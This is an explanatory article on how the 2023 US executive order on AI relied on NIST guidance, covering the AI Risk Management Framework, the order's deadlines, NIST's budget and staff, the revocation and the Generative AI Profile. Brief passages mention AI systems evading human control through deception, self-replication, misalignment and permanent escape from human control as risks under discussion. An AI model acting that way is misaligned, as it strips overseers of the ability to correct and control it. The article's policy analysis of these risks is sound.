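# How the 2023 US executive order on AI relied on NIST guidance and voluntary standards

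## What the 2023 order asked NIST to do

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order's text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. It covers subjects from visas for AI researchers to consumer fraud and the use of AI in hospitals.

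Biden's order relied heavily on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to address the safety of AI models themselves. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance on the risks of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), on building AI models securely, and on red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing to find flaws or dangerous abilities in a system. NIST cannot require companies to follow this guidance, so the order's effect depended partly on what NIST wrote and partly on which other officials had to use it.

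### An agency without regulatory power

NIST is a laboratory inside the Commerce Department. In section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress gives it the tasks of keeping the national standards of measurement, assisting industry, advising government on technical problems, and cooperating with others in establishing "voluntary consensus standards". The section gives it no power to license products, inspect companies or fine anyone, and a US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. IEEE's *Nist Standards* uses the common label for NIST, a "non-regulatory agency".

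Congress went further in one field and wrote limits into law for NIST's work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and hospitals. NIST may not prescribe specific solutions or products in this work, and no federal, state or local agency may use what companies tell NIST during it to regulate them. The second limit presumably makes companies more willing to talk, which helps an agency that has to learn about a technology from the people who build it.

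NIST does write some documents that federal agencies must obey. Under section 278g-3 of the same title of the U.S. Code, it develops minimum information-security requirements for agencies, and it tells them that they cannot waive its Federal Information Processing Standards. But the obligation comes from Congress, through the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. One of the order's products belongs to NIST's Special Publication 800 series on computer security. NIST explains that "shall" in these publications marks what a reader needs to do to implement them correctly, while a statute, regulation or policy determines whether anyone has to implement them. Organisations outside the federal government adopt the series voluntarily unless a contract obliges them to.

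Biden chose topics and set deadlines for NIST's work under existing law. Congress had assigned NIST's functions to the Secretary of Commerce "acting through the Director" of NIST, and the Secretary answers to the president. Congress had also authorised this kind of work. Section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, in force since January 2021, makes advancing AI standards and guidelines part of NIST's mission and allows NIST to support auditing benchmarks and set up testbeds.

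President Biden could not have gone beyond NIST's existing job, for instance by letting it punish a company. Section 13 made the whole order subject to existing law and available appropriations, which mattered a good deal for an agency as short of money as NIST. The same section states that the order creates no rights that a person could enforce against the government in court, so no outsider could sue over a missed deadline.

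### Guidelines, consensus standards and regulations

Here, a guideline is a document that an agency writes itself, after public comment, and that is binding only if another rule makes it so. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, described below, is an example.

A consensus standard comes from a standards body that follows certain procedural rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, lists these rules in Circular A-119, revised in 2016. They call for openness to interested parties, a balance in which no single interest dominates, due process, an appeals procedure, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. ISO 42001, which is also voluntary, is an example from the International Organization for Standardization that covers managing AI within an organisation. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* lists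 it with NIST's framework among the documents that US state legislatures now point companies to.

A regulation is compulsory. OMB uses the World Trade Organization's definition of a technical regulation, a document on product characteristics or production methods "with which compliance is mandatory". In section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order, for example, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud-computing providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. For that he invoked emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He invoked no comparable powers for NIST's documents.

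People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. OMB's general definition of a "standard" covers guidelines for processes and management practices, so a NIST guideline may count as a standard for some purposes. A bipartisan House task force on AI took a narrower view in 2024. Its members wrote that NIST's framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and is not a standards document, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology.

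The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to use consensus standards rather than standards the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and to explain any exception to OMB. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets an agency use other standards or write its own. In late 2023 there were few consensus standards for testing very capable AI models, which left room for NIST's guidance. Biden evidently meant that guidance at least partly as a stopgap, since he told NIST to write its guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST can publish a guideline in months because it settles the text itself, but that also means nobody outside NIST has agreed to the result.

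### The AI Risk Management Framework

Much of the order builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published nine months earlier. Congress had asked for "a voluntary risk management framework" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to work on it. To write the framework, NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The order's definition of AI also comes from the 2020 Act, as the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter shows.

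The AI RMF organises the work of an organisation that builds or uses AI under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. One item asks that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, another that the organisation keep an inventory of its AI systems.
- Map establishes what a system is for, who might use it and whom it could affect. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
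- Measure is testing and tracking, before release and during use, with statements of how uncertain the results are.
- Manage is acting on the results, by reducing a risk, watching it, or withdrawing the system.

NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, with 19 subcategories under Govern and 18 under Map. The list is not meant as a checklist, and an organisation may use all or part of it. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It asks each organisation to determine and document its own risk tolerance, within existing legal requirements. A company with a high risk tolerance could therefore follow the framework and still release a dangerous system, as long as it documented that it accepted the danger. NIST also acknowledged in 2023 that experts did not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and it left evaluating whether the framework works to future activities.

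These choices are reasonable for a document meant to suit a hospital, a bank and an AI laboratory. They also make the document an awkward basis for a mandate, because an inspector could check that a company had a risk tolerance and a process but would have no numerical limit to hold it to.

### The assignments and their deadlines

Section 4.1(a) contains the order's first and largest set of tasks for NIST. The table lists the main assignments to NIST, or to the Commerce Department on subjects NIST handled for it, with the calendar date of each deadline.

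| Section | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Write a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's guidance on building secure software, for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially harmful ones | 26 July 2024 |
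| 4.1(a)(ii) | Establish red-teaming guidelines, including guidelines on managing the safety of dual-use foundation models, and help make testbeds available | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start work with industry on technical specifications for screening DNA orders | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
| 4.5(a) | Report on methods for labelling, detecting and tracing AI-made content | 26 June 2024 (240 days) |
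| 4.5(b) | Turn that report into guidance | 180 days after the report |
| 9(b) | Write guidelines to help agencies judge differential privacy, a mathematical technique for sharing data about groups without exposing individuals | 29 October 2024 (365 days) |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Write guidelines and tools to help agencies apply OMB's minimum practices for their own use of AI | 90 days after OMB's guidance |
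| 11(b)(i) | Plan US engagement abroad on AI standards | 26 July 2024 |
| 11(c)(i) | Help the State Department and the US Agency for International Development write a playbook on AI in global development, using the AI RMF | 29 October 2024 |

The order required NIST to finish the two companion documents, but only to launch an initiative on benchmarks and to "initiate an effort" with industry on DNA screening. The benchmarks were arguably the hardest task, since they come closest to the measurement problem that NIST had described as unsolved a few months earlier, so the soft wording was probably realistic.

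Several of the tasks depend on the term "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined it as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that can do many different things and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. His examples were substantially helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still counted. For these tasks, NIST in effect had to write guidance on the most capable systems and on dangers that its general framework had hardly addressed.

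The work on DNA concerned companies that make genetic material to order. Screening means checking what a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before shipping it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was to set the screening framework, and NIST was to support it by developing specifications, database practices, implementation guides and ways to check conformity "for possible use" by the companies.

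Section 4.5 covers watermarks and other labels on AI-generated content, tools that detect such content, records of where content came from, and ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of real people. Biden directed the section to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department assigned the writing it required to NIST.

### How other provisions relied on NIST's documents

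The table describes a publishing programme, but the order went further. In other sections, Biden told officials with powers that NIST lacks to refer to what NIST wrote. Each of the four most important links to NIST's work relied on a different source of authority.

Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) tied NIST's work most directly to AI companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of potential dual-use foundation models. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Among other things, developers had to report how their models performed in red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed,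 they had to report any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

With common guidance, officials could presumably have compared results across companies. But the clause only required companies to disclose their results. It did not expressly require them to run tests, and no result would have barred a model from release. Commerce had not finalized its reporting rule when Trump revoked the order.

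Section 4.3(a) was the order's clearest attempt to make voluntary NIST text compulsory for private companies. It told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI RMF, "as appropriate", into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure by 27 April 2024. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the president's national security adviser and the director of OMB were to coordinate regulators as they took steps to mandate the guidelines "or appropriate portions thereof".

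It had two weaknesses. Biden could only encourage independent regulatory agencies to take part, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversee some of the most important infrastructure. The second weakness was timing, because even if Homeland Security had finished on schedule, the 240 days would have ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before a new president took office.

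Section 4.4(b)(iii) directed every agency that funds life-sciences research to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow OSTP's screening framework. This gave suppliers with many academic customers a stronger incentive to follow the framework than suppliers with none. The condition did not cover NIST's specifications, which suppliers could choose whether to use.

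Biden had the most control over the government's own use of AI. Section 10.1(b) gave OMB 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue guidance to agencies, including required minimum practices for any use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB was to derive these practices, where appropriate, from NIST's AI RMF and from OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House statement of principles. The order's examples include assessing data quality, monitoring systems after deployment, and having a person consider the case when AI contributes to a decision against someone. Once OMB issued its guidance, NIST had 90 days to write more detailed guidelines to help agencies follow these practices. OMB also had 180 days from issuing its guidance to find a way to bring government contracts for AI into line with it, which could extend the requirements to private vendors.

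The design has advantages. NIST has technical staff and long experience consulting industry, the other bodies have legal powers, and none of them had to wait for Congress. Federal computer security already works in roughly this way. NIST writes standards, and a statute requires agencies to follow them. But only Congress can repeal that statute, whereas the 2023 order's instructions to use NIST's documents came mostly from the president, and any later president could withdraw them without Congress. Many of those instructions also applied only "as appropriate".

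### What the revocation ended and what it left standing

Trump withdrew them on his first day in office with Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In March he reported the revocation to Congress in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The letter cites the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, presumably because Biden had used emergency powers for the rules on cloud providers.

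The revocation ended the order's instructions for regulators to mandate the infrastructure guidelines and for Commerce to collect red-teaming results. Some steps were not yet due at that point. For example, section 4.5(c) required OMB to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their official content, but only after Commerce had finished its report and then its guidance. If each step had taken all the time allowed, OMB's deadline would have been in June 2025.

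The documents NIST had already published remained available. Because they were voluntary, they contained no obligations for a president to repeal, and companies could keep using them. NIST's statutory mandate for AI did not change, and neither did the AI RMF, which rests on the 2020 Act and predates the order. Memoranda and funding conditions that agencies had issued in the meantime did not end automatically either, and officials had to withdraw or replace them one by one.

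In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the new administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to NIST's online *Executive Summary* of the framework. One of the six categories under Govern concerns workforce diversity, so the instruction affects the core of the document as well as its introduction. NIST lists the revised version as in progress.

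NIST has also continued to produce new guidance. Its AI testing centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which NIST lists as Special Publication 2400-801. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US official documents have used in place of AI since autumn 2026, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using SI.

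## How NIST met the deadlines: money, staff and consultation

On 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days Biden had allowed, NIST released three finished documents, one draft and a piece of testing software. Congress cut NIST's budget that year, and the agency had stopped hiring. The three finished documents built on work NIST had begun before the order. The draft, on preventing misuse of the most capable models, covered the newest subject and was arguably the document the order needed most.

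### From the request for information to the July documents

NIST took its first public step on 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, when it announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium. This group of outside organisations would help the new AI Safety Institute, NIST's AI testing body, develop ways to measure AI systems. The institute became CAISI in 2025 and was called CAISSI by October 2026.

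NIST then invited comments on generative AI, evaluation, red-teaming, synthetic content and international standards in a notice of 21 December (NIST 2023). It gave people 43 days, over Christmas and New Year, and capped each submission at 25 pages. Some of the questions were very basic, such as how to define an error or an incident, who should sit on a red team, and whether a red team should examine a model, the system around it or a particular deployment. NIST had seven months to turn the answers into guidelines.

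NIST also refused confidential submissions, since all comments would become public records. This rule is normal for consultations but was awkward for this subject. Companies that had tested whether their own models could help with weapons or cyberattacks would presumably want to keep the details secret, so NIST was least likely to receive the evidence most useful for red-teaming guidelines.

Twelve industry groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked for at least 60 more days. They complained that the questions were complex and that NIST had posted them during a holiday period. A 60-day extension would have moved the closing date to 2 April, less than four weeks before NIST published its drafts, so NIST could hardly have agreed and still kept to Biden's timetable.

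NIST had set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, four months before the order, and the group grew to more than 2,500 members. This gave NIST about a year to prepare the Generative AI Profile. For the secure-development guidance, NIST extended its existing SSDF and held an online workshop in January 2024.

NIST then released four drafts and announced a new measurement programme on 29 April 2024, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*. It took comments until 2 June, which left it 54 days to read them, revise the drafts and publish.

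| Product | 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Draft | Final |
| SSDF companion for AI models (SP 800-218A) | Draft | Final |
| Plan for global engagement on AI standards (AI 100-5) | Draft | Final |
| Report on synthetic content (AI 100-4) | Draft | Still a draft, final in November 2024 |
| Misuse-risk guidelines (AI 800-1) | Not yet public | First draft |
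| Dioptra, software for testing how attacks degrade a model | Not yet public | Released |

NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* counts five products in response to the order, since the report on synthetic content was not among the July releases. The count is fair, but it treats the misuse-risk guidelines the same as the finished documents. Biden had told NIST to establish guidelines on red-teaming and on the safety of dual-use foundation models by that date. On that day, developers of those models got a first draft of the misuse-risk guidelines, with comments open until 9 September. The other documents had reached that stage in April.

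### What the schedule cut short

NIST took about 18 months to produce AI RMF 1.0, from a request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023, and released a concept paper and two full drafts in that time. For its 2024 documents, it had seven months from the request for information to publication, and it released one draft of each before the final version.

To meet the deadlines, NIST dropped the concept paper and the second draft. The second draft is probably the greater loss, because it shows outsiders how an agency responded to their objections and lets them object again. Nobody outside government had a formal chance to comment on the changes NIST made between April and July before they became final. NIST can revise its guidelines at any time, which reduces the problem as long as it has the staff to do so.

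A consensus standard takes even longer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) puts the usual time from proposal to publication at about three years, much of it spent on drafts that its national members comment and vote on. If a committee had started on the day Biden signed the order, it would have finished around October 2026, about 21 months after Trump revoked the order. Developers had replaced the models of 2023 several times by then, which is an argument for letting NIST write guidance first and standards bodies follow.

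### The consortium

NIST's consortium was meant to supply expertise that the agency could not afford to hire. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share work. The laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay the partner. Axios reported in early 2024 that companies had to pay $1,000 to join, and its sources saw the fee as a way for NIST to offset costs.

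More than 280 organisations joined the group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta were among them, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not join (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The group started work in January 2024, about three months before the first drafts, so it probably had more chance to influence the July documents than the April ones.

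On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, called for new members, and said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of US-made AI. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. That suggests a long pause, though NIST gives no date for when work stopped.

The name no longer includes the word "safety", but some of the old programme survives. Of the six task groups, one is restarting earlier work on chemical and biological security, another works on evaluation methods, and a third is helping write a draft standard for testing AI systems.

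NIST also limits what members may say publicly about their participation. The amended agreement provides a set paragraph they may use to describe it, and NIST says they should make no further public statements. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send NIST the text first. The set paragraph states that NIST does not endorse any product, so one aim is presumably to stop companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement. The limits also make it harder for outsiders to learn from members how the work is going, which is a drawback for a body meant to build shared methods.

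### Money and staff during the 270 days

Biden signed the order one month into the 2024 fiscal year, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. Congress had not yet passed a budget for the year, so NIST began the work on stopgap funding.

Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?*, published while Congress was still negotiating the 2024 budget, put NIST's annual budget at just over $1.6 billion and its staff at about 3,400. In its 2024 request, written before the order, NIST had asked for $5 million for AI research, to develop benchmarks with companies and universities. The budget Congress passed in March 2024 gave NIST about $1.46 billion, including up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. The total was roughly a tenth less than in 2023.

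NIST had to absorb the cut while doing this work. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring, reduced its number of students and postdocs, and cut back some programmes (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's work on AI but said its resources were "spread exceptionally thin" and worried that the new duties would distract it from its core programmes.

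Building repairs competed for the same money. Axios put the maintenance backlog at nearly $900 million, about 90 times the amount that the institute's backers in the Senate had requested for the institute. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the May hearing that the state of the buildings was damaging morale and in some cases endangering staff.

Senator Todd Young, who had requested the $10 million with Martin Heinrich, called it "a modest expenditure, relatively speaking", and an executive at the technology lobby TechNet called it inadequate. Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the budget, defended it as a reasonable start while Congress worked out what it needed to do about AI.

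The British government put an initial £100 million, about $125 million, into a taskforce on frontier AI that became the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. This was not an annual budget, so a direct ratio would exaggerate the gap with US funding. Still, Britain put far more into its institute at the start than the US did, despite having a much smaller economy and few of the leading AI developers.

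### The dispute over RAND

NIST could not hire enough specialists and had to look for them elsewhere, which drew criticism almost at once. In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to Locascio about the institute. NIST planned to fund research by outside organisations, and they complained that it had published nothing about how it would choose them. They also doubted the quality of AI safety research, which they described as often "self-referential" and lacking criticism from subject experts.

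Politico reported that the money was meant for RAND, a large policy research organisation in California. The choice was sensitive because Politico had also reported that RAND staff helped to draft the 2023 order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety research. A grant without open competition would have looked like a reward to an organisation that had helped create the work.

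A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was exploring options for a competitive process to support research partnerships. This addressed the complaint about procedure but did little about the underlying shortage of independent experts. In late 2023, few people had studied how a language model might help someone make a weapon, and many of them worked for the developers or depended on grants from a handful of donors. Any quick choice of partner would therefore have raised some question of independence. A competition would take months, and NIST had seven months left before its deadline.

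The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposes a more formal way to bring in outside money. Congress would create an independent charity to raise private funds for NIST's work, modeled on the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion for public health since 1995. The charity could pay for fellowships with salaries closer to those at AI companies, or for fast evaluations of new models.

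The federation acknowledges the objection that donors would want influence. It cites claims that the National Football League tried to influence the choice of researchers for a brain-injury study that the league was funding through a similar foundation. The federation proposes banning anonymous gifts and giving donors no say over projects. These rules would help, but they would not stop a foundation from depending on the few donors who care about a subject, which was part of the problem with RAND.

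### Staff, standards and budgets since the revocation

NIST lost two leaders around the time the order was revoked. Its director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates US standards work. Elizabeth Kelly, director of NIST's AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in February. Axios described NIST's work under the order as "waning".

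Later that month, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, chiefly those on probation. Meyer pointed out that this could end the institute, which was so new that most of its staff were on probation. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer probationary employees, and the institute continued under its new name.

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to speed up consensus standards by preparing "zero drafts". NIST collects views on a topic, publishes an outline, writes and revises a full draft, and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The standards body starts from this draft but still follows its own procedure and may change the text. NIST hopes to combine speed with wide participation, which it describes as hard to do. The project is also a sensible answer to the weakness of the 2024 documents, since the people who will use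 the standards get to agree to them.

So far the pilot has been slow. It covers public documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. NIST (2025) published an outline on testing and took comments until 12 September 2025. The first full draft, on documentation, came out in July 2026 (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026), and NIST took comments on it until 16 September. Reaching a first draft on the easier of the two topics took about 16 months, almost twice the time Biden gave NIST to finish four documents. The draft on testing will set out a general framework without specific methods, so it will not settle how to measure a dangerous ability.

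The budget has recovered on paper. The table uses figures from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials. The laboratory programmes column is the one that matters for AI guidance.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | Total without projects chosen by members of Congress | Laboratory programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 |
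| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 1,183.9 | 843.9 |
| 2027, president's request | 854.0 | 854.0 | 729.2 |
| 2027, House bill | 1,299.8 | 1,025.2 | 725.4 |

NIST's total funding rose by 60% in 2026, but nearly all of the increase was for particular projects in the states and districts of members of Congress, and laboratory funding fell slightly. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the 2026 bill as a rejection of the administration's plan to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, which is accurate but incomplete. The House bill for 2027 would give NIST far more in total than Trump requested, but slightly less for its laboratories. It would also keep a programme for small manufacturers that Trump wanted to end.

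The institute is an exception to the cuts. Trump's 2027 request would raise its budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, for work that includes testing commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats and analysing Chinese models. NIST's laboratory budget would shrink by about 14%. The request would leave the institute larger than it was in 2024 and NIST as a whole smaller.

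Congress has not settled NIST's funding for fiscal year 2027. The Senate's draft bill came out in November 2026, after what McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) describes as a long delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST. Stopgap funding expires on 11 December, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts.

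A separate bill would establish the institute in law; at present the Commerce Department could close it. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but appropriations bills would still decide how much the institute gets.

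Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed one amendment to provide $100 million a year and another to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the institute could hire, then withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher sum but did not want to endanger the bill.

### Capacity against legal force

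Many people who followed NIST's work in 2024 thought its main problem was a lack of money and staff. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Axios that the White House and Congress had for years neglected "the suffocation of NIST". Government Executive quoted Heather West, a senior director of cybersecurity and privacy services at the law firm Venable, who expected the resource constraints to become "very clear at some point". In a later proposal, the federation wrote that NIST had received less than it requested every year since 2022, and cited government auditors on the agency's difficulty competing for technical staff.

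The July documents only partly support this view. NIST delivered both companion documents on time despite a shrinking budget and a hiring freeze. With more money it might have produced a second draft or a better text, but companies would still have had no obligation to read the documents. The order's plan to make the AI RMF compulsory for critical infrastructure depended on regulators acting before the next president took office, not on NIST's capacity, because the framework already existed.

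Britain's AI institute is a rough comparison because it had plenty of money but, like NIST, no power to compel developers. It could hire researchers and run more tests of its own, but it still needed companies' consent to examine a model before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given that consent. Money apparently does not replace legal power, though it makes an agency a more useful partner for companies that choose to cooperate.

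The argument that NIST lacked capacity is strongest on red-teaming, where the order had some legal force. Developers of the largest models had to report test results based on NIST's guidance, but that guidance was still in draft at the deadline, so the reporting requirement lacked a common method. More staff would probably have helped, though they would have faced the same unsolved measurement problems. For the most capable systems, lack of capacity was a serious limit because it weakened one of the few requirements through which NIST's text could bind a company. For the rest of the programme, lack of legal force seems the better explanation.

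Congress has so far responded mainly to the shortage of capacity. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill along with others that would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines on federal data for training AI, develop voluntary resources for documenting models, and run a voluntary programme to track AI flaws.

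## The Generative AI Profile

Biden's order called for a generative AI companion to the AI RMF, and NIST published it on the day of the deadline. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the same main title as the original framework, so most people call it by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or its number, AI 600-1.

A NIST profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. NIST wrote this one for generative AI in every sector, so the same text covers both a laboratory that trains the largest models and a hospital that has bought a chatbot. That wide audience accounts for much of the criticism the profile has received.

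Organisations that follow the AI RMF assign responsibilities, test their systems and keep records, but the framework contains little about what tends to go wrong with language models. NIST added this in the Generative AI Profile, which lists 12 risks and suggests 212 voluntary actions for managing them.

### The 12 risks

NIST chose risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
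|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| Confabulation | False output that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and inferences about people from scattered information |
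| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources that models consume in training and use |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become attached to it |
| Information integrity | Cheaper production of misleading content, including disinformation campaigns |
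| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from suppliers that nobody can trace or has checked |

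The profile lists risks in alphabetical order, so a risk's position doesn't indicate its importance. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but gives no figures for either. The list includes both help with building a nuclear weapon and copyright infringement, but NIST doesn't say which a company should spend more on.

NIST had asked for advice on how to group the risks. *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommended the grouping that would make the list easiest to act on. In a footnote to the final text, NIST gave one possible grouping (malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society as a whole) but left the choice to each organisation.

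NIST also limited the list to risks that had some evidence behind them in 2024, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. Most entries fit this limit well. For example, NIST could cite a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and training datasets that contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

Under the same rule, NIST left out the loss of human control over AI systems, which at least two organisations had asked it to include. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) proposed a category for misalignment, where a system's objectives or behaviour depart from what people intend. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted NIST to at least mention the risk that AI systems permanently escape human control.

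The evidence for these risks was thin in mid-2024, so NIST had a defensible reason to wait. But Biden's order had already listed evading human control through deception among the abilities that make a model a dual-use foundation model, so the subject fell within the order. NIST quotes the order's definition in a footnote but stops just before the part about dangerous abilities. The profile mentions AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, only once, in a list of security threats, and that gap looks worse now than it did then.

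### How the numbering works

Each action has a code that ties it to a subcategory of the AI RMF. In GV-1.3-002, for example, GV stands for Govern, 1.3 is the subcategory on how much risk management a system needs given the organisation's risk tolerance, and 002 marks the second action that NIST suggests under that subcategory. The codes for the other functions begin with MP, MS and MG. NIST also lists the risks that each action addresses and, for each group of actions, the kinds of work involved, such as deployment or procurement.

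A company that already uses the AI RMF can add the profile's new actions to its existing processes, without building a separate programme for generative AI. Measure has the most actions, with 72, followed by Govern with 58, Manage with 43 and Map with 39.

NIST covered only part of the framework, including 15 of the 19 subcategories under Govern and 9 of the 18 under Map. Its public working group had concentrated on four topics: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. Most of the actions deal with these topics, so the number of actions for a risk is a poor guide to its importance. About a third of the 212 actions are tagged for information integrity, largely because of the interest in tracing content. Only four are tagged for environmental impacts.

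### A chatbot that gives false answers

NIST describes confabulation, which most people call hallucination, as a natural result of how language models work. The models predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, so they can produce a sentence that is likely but false. They can also invent citations or steps of reasoning that seem to support a wrong answer, which makes the error harder to notice.

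Suppose a health insurer wants to use a model licensed from a developer for a website chatbot that answers customers' questions about their coverage. The profile has 18 actions tagged for confabulation.

The insurer would start with Govern. Under GV-1.3-002, it would set minimum performance thresholds and make them part of the decision to launch. It might require the chatbot to answer 98 out of 100 test questions correctly, but it would have to choose that figure itself because NIST suggests none. GV-5.1-002 concerns what users learn before they start. NIST's wording is unclear, but the insurer would presumably read it as a reason to warn customers that answers may be wrong.

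No action under Map is tagged for confabulation. Subcategory Map 2.2 is about documenting the limits of a system's knowledge, but both of its actions concern where data and content come from. The most useful actions for confabulation are MP-2.3-001, on comparing output with known correct answers, which is the most basic test for it, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking. NIST tagged both for information integrity, so an insurer that searched the tables for confabulation would miss them.

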